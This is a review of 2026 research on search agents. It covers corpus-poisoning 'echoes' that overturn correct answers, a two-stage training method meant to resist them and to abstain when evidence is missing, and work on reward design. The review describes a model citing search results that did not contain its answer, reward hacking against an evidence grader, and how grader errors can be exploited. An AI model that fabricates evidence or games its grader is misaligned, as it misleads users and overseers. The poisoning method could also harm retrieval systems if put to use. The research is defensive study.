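In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) planted false claims in a copy of Wikipedia and counted how many correct answers search models then abandoned. They used 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with one primary passage that states the answer. For each question, a language model wrote up to eight paraphrases, called echoes, of a short, unsupported claim that gives a wrong answer. The primary passage stayed in the index throughout. In the standard test, the models could search up to four times and saw three passages per search.

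One question asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The answer is 1887, when William Randolph Hearst took over a newspaper, but the echoes gave 1890. Search-R1 searched once, got echoes as its top three results and answered 1890.

Eight echoes overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers across five base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven search models trained by reinforcement learning. Larger models did no better. The echoes overturned 63% of these answers for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 61% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These percentages cover only the minority of questions that a model got right at first. Search-R1's accuracy over all the questions fell from 26.3% to 6.8%.

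Echoes of the true answer instead raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57% in the four models compared. The models therefore followed repeated claims whether or not they were true. Both kinds of echo also cut Search-R1's searches from about 2.5 per question to 1.9.

Eight echoes overturned 25–34% of a model's correct answers when it retrieved the primary passage and 70–85% when it didn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that echoes work mainly by filling the top results and ending the search early. But another of their experiments suggests that finding the passage is not enough to protect a correct answer. Forcing Search-R1 to search at least three times raised how often it found the primary passage from 14.0% to 29.5%, but the share of its correct answers overturned by eight echoes fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. The model used some of the extra searches only to look up the false answer, and it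 sometimes followed the echoes even after finding the passage.

### Abstention when the evidence is gone

In another test, Yang and colleagues hid the primary passage and related passages that gave the answer, so the model should abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. In three training runs with Search-R1's exact-match reward, the abstention rate fell to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps, as expected from a reward that encourages guessing.

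All the models in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so even the 47% doesn't show that the untrained model noticed the missing evidence. With a prompt that allowed abstention, the released Search-R1 model abstained on 36.6% of questions without evidence and 30.2% of those with it.

On one of the two test sets, the released AWA-RL model never explicitly declined a question, although its developers had trained it to abstain. In 60% of its attempts, it asked for a fifth search when the limit was four. Raising the limit to eight increased abstention only to about 0.5%. Yang and colleagues used the model's own prompt format, so the cause may be the search software or the choice of released model. In either case, this test did not reproduce the abstention that the developers had measured.

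### EchoSpec's two training stages

EchoSpec trains a model on altered copies of the search index, each with a known right response:

| Change to the index | Right response |
|---|---|
| Extra copies of the primary passage | Original answer |
| Echoes of a false claim | Original answer |
| Echoes of the true claim | Original answer |
| Primary passage edited to give another answer | The new answer |
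| Primary passage removed | Abstain |

True and false echoes are identical except for the answer, so the model can't succeed by learning to distrust a style of writing.

The first stage teaches the model to keep searching. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model attempts each training question with a hint that names the chain of articles leading to the answer. Yang and colleagues keep an attempt only if the Qwen model finds the primary passage and answers correctly, or abstains after at least three searches when that passage is missing. The Qwen model must also discover each article from the question or earlier search results, and never mention the hint. They then remove the hints and train the smaller model to imitate the attempts they kept.

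The second stage is group-based reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with the primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Correct, without the primary passage | 0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.1 |

The penalty λ is fixed at 0.1. By the λ/(1 + λ) rule, a model that has found the primary passage should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%. If the evidence is available but the model hasn't found it, the threshold is 29%. The model can't tell whether a passage it hasn't found is missing altogether, so the possible reward of 1 for abstaining raises the threshold further. The model also gets a bonus of up to 0.45 for finding the relevant articles, which doesn't depend on the answer and so doesn't favour answering or abstaining.

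This stage omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the division cancels the size of the penalty in groups without a correct answer. When Yang and colleagues kept the division, the model abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. This is direct evidence from a search model that the cancellation Girgis and colleagues describe can cause excessive abstention.

### What EchoSpec fixed

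| % of questions | Correct answers overturned by 8 echoes | Primary passage found, 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes | Abstained, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG filter | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 48.0 |
| Exact-match reward | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| First stage only | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 33.1 |
| Second stage only | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.5 |
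| Both stages, no penalty (λ = 0) | 29.3 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| EchoSpec | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| EchoSpec, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 52.5 |

Eight echoes still overturned 28.9% of correct answers on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs, and 30.4% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The penalty for wrong answers barely changed this figure, but it increased abstention. The second stage didn't help on its own, so the improvement depended on first showing the model how to search past the echoes. Training with a reliability constraint on only a clean index would give the model no such examples, and nothing in these results suggests that the model would resist echoes.

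TrustRAG, a training-free filter that removes clusters of suspicious passages, left fewer answers overturned than EchoSpec. But it often removed the echoes without finding the right passage, so its accuracy was lower. Combining the two methods reduced the share of answers overturned to 12.8% and raised accuracy to 19.0%.

EchoSpec also didn't teach Qwen2.5-7B to recognise missing evidence very well. The model abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which abstained on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

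On seven ordinary question sets, EchoSpec answered 34.9% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. Its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 47.1%, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. EchoSpec gave about 39 wrong answers per hundred questions, while Search-R1, which almost never abstained, gave about 62.

### A new search engine and new wording

Yang and colleagues trained EchoSpec with E5, a search engine that matches passages by meaning, then tested it with two other engines without retraining. Eight echoes overturned 29.4% of correct answers with BGE, which also matches by meaning, and 25.1% with BM25, which matches keywords. The TrustRAG filter on the untrained model did worse with BM25, where the share rose from 22.8% to 33.4%. EchoSpec's search behavior therefore doesn't depend on one ranking method, but all three engines searched the same Wikipedia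 passages.

Changing the wording of the false claims did more damage. The training echoes came from Qwen3-32B. In testing, similar echoes from that model overturned 19.0% of correct answers, while echoes from another model, Phi-4, overturned 38.8%. EchoSpec found the primary passage almost as often in both tests. When it didn't find the passage, it abstained on 30.6% of questions with Qwen3-32B's echoes and 15.2% with Phi-4's. Its abstention therefore seems to depend partly on the style of the training text, even though style couldn't help it tell true echoes from false ones.

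### Answers that don't use the search results

A model can also ignore what it retrieves. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes Search-R1's answer to a question about where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. None of the retrieved documents named the place, but the model wrote that the search results showed it was Paris. Because Paris is correct, a correctness reward gives this attempt full marks. The paper calls such unsupported reasoning "evidence fabrication".

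SOAR separates retrieved information from remembered information. For each query, the search engine returns three passages. At the same time, the same model receives the query without its earlier reasoning and lists relevant facts from memory. The main attempt then continues with both sets, labelled "external" and "internal". Before answering, the model must state which set it relied on.

A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the right format earns 0.2. The source-consistency reward adds 0.1 if the answer matches the source the model declares. By default, a simple text match checks this. The reward encourages the model to label its source honestly, but it doesn't check whether the source is right. A wrong answer can still earn the 0.1 if the model recalls it from memory and labels it "internal", or copies it from a search result and labels it "external".

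GPT-5.6-Sol, a commercial model, judged whether each attempt's reasoning depended on the information provided:

| Fabricated evidence (%), 3B model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57 | 24.14 | 16.08 |
| SOAR without the source-consistency reward | 2.75 | 10.79 | 6.75 |
| SOAR | 1.34 | 6.92 | 4.05 |

The fall from 16.08% to 4.05% is 12 percentage points, or the reported 74.8% reduction. More than three quarters of it came from separating the sources, without the extra reward. Some of the reduction may come from how fabrication is defined. SOAR puts remembered facts in the same information block as the retrieved passages, and the judge's instructions refer to that block. If the judge saw the whole block, it would count a claim from memory as supported once the model had listed it there.

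SOAR was also more accurate than Search-R1, scoring 0.414 against 0.372 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.448 against 0.415 with the 7-billion-parameter model. In a small test with live web search, SOAR answered 25.2% of questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for Search-R1. When Huang and colleagues put misleading passages into 5% of the training examples, SOAR's accuracy fell by about 2 points and Search-R1's by about 4. This experiment tests resistance to bad training data, whereas EchoSpec's echoes test a model after training.

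### Rewarding the use of evidence

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services, Penn State and Yale measured the same problem in smaller steps. They checked whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. Together, the second and third checks trace an answer back to the evidence, but both are loose. For the second, a language model judges only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, and the third mainly tests whether the answer's text appears in the reasoning.

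On HotpotQA, Search-R1's reasoning used the retrieved text in 56% of cases. A version with an added reward for correct formatting did so in only 24%, and often went straight to another search without discussing the results. Its accuracy was slightly higher, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with VERITAS, which adds small rewards for these checks to the reward for a correct answer. The version that rewarded only the use of retrieved text raised that score from 0.608 to 0.697, averaged over seven question sets, and accuracy from 0.431 to 0.447. The share of answers that appeared in the preceding reasoning also rose, from 0.808 to 0.869.

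The improvement varied with the type of question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not in the training data, the score for using retrieved text barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354. But accuracy rose more on that dataset than on any other, from 0.381 to 0.423. So better use of evidence, at least as this score measures it, can't explain all of the gain in accuracy.

### What a faulty grader does to a constraint

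A constraint limits the error rate that the grader reports. Let F be the share of answers that are confident and wrong, and K the share that are confident and correct. If the grader accepts a fraction a of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction b of the correct ones, the measured false-certain rate is:

measured rate = (1 − a) · F + b · K

If the limit on confident wrong answers is 10% of all answers, a grader that accepts one wrong answer in five allows a true rate of up to 12.5%. A grader that rejects one correct answer in ten makes the limit too strict. If half of all answers are confident and correct, those rejections add 5 points to the measured rate, so the true rate has to stay below 5%. The model may then learn to mark correct answers as uncertain. Exact match tends to reject correct answers, while a language model used as a grader can make either error.

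Error rates of this size are realistic. VERITAS's reward model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, and HalluHard's judge agreed with its annotators slightly less often. Reinforcement learning can also make the errors more common, because it rewards answers that the grader wrongly accepts. For instance, a model might learn to answer "Seoul or Daegu" if the grader accepted it. With a constraint, the multiplier would keep increasing the reward for such answers while the measured rate stayed above the limit.

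The clearest sign of this problem is in SafeSearch, where a different judge model rated a larger share of answers harmful, although a stricter judge could explain part of the increase. In VERITAS, the same model supplied the training reward for using evidence and scored the finished system, so some of the reported improvement could come from exploiting that reward. The human check doesn't rule this out, because its examples came from Search-R1, not from the model trained on the reward.

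Xu and colleagues report what they call reward hacking. When they applied the evidence reward from the start of training, the model scored 0.766 for its use of retrieved text and 0.433 for accuracy. Delaying the reward until after the first pass through the data lowered the first score to 0.697 and raised accuracy to 0.447. The early reward shifted training away from accuracy, but the model was still as accurate as Search-R1, so the result is weak evidence that it had learned to deceive the grader.

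SOAR's comparison of graders doesn't answer the question either. Replacing the text match with Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker during training raised average accuracy only from 0.416 to 0.419, but Huang and colleagues report no fabrication rates for this comparison. They also checked 200 of GPT-5.6-Sol's fabrication judgements by hand and agreed with 197. Because fabrication was rare, a judge that missed many of the fabrications could still have scored well on this check.

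### Which models and search engines these tests cover

| | Models trained | Search in training | Other search tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoSpec | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama-3.1-8B | E5 on Wikipedia | BGE and BM25 on Wikipedia |
| SOAR | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | E5 on Wikipedia | Live web search |
| VERITAS | Qwen2.5 7B | E5 on Wikipedia | None |

The Deliberative Searcher extends the tests to models with 72 billion parameters and live Google searches, but its benchmarks didn't include planted echoes or deliberately deleted evidence. EchoSpec, SOAR and VERITAS used commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic only as graders. These experiments therefore don't show whether any developer of a leading 2026 model uses constraints in its search training, or whether models that large would fail in the same ways.
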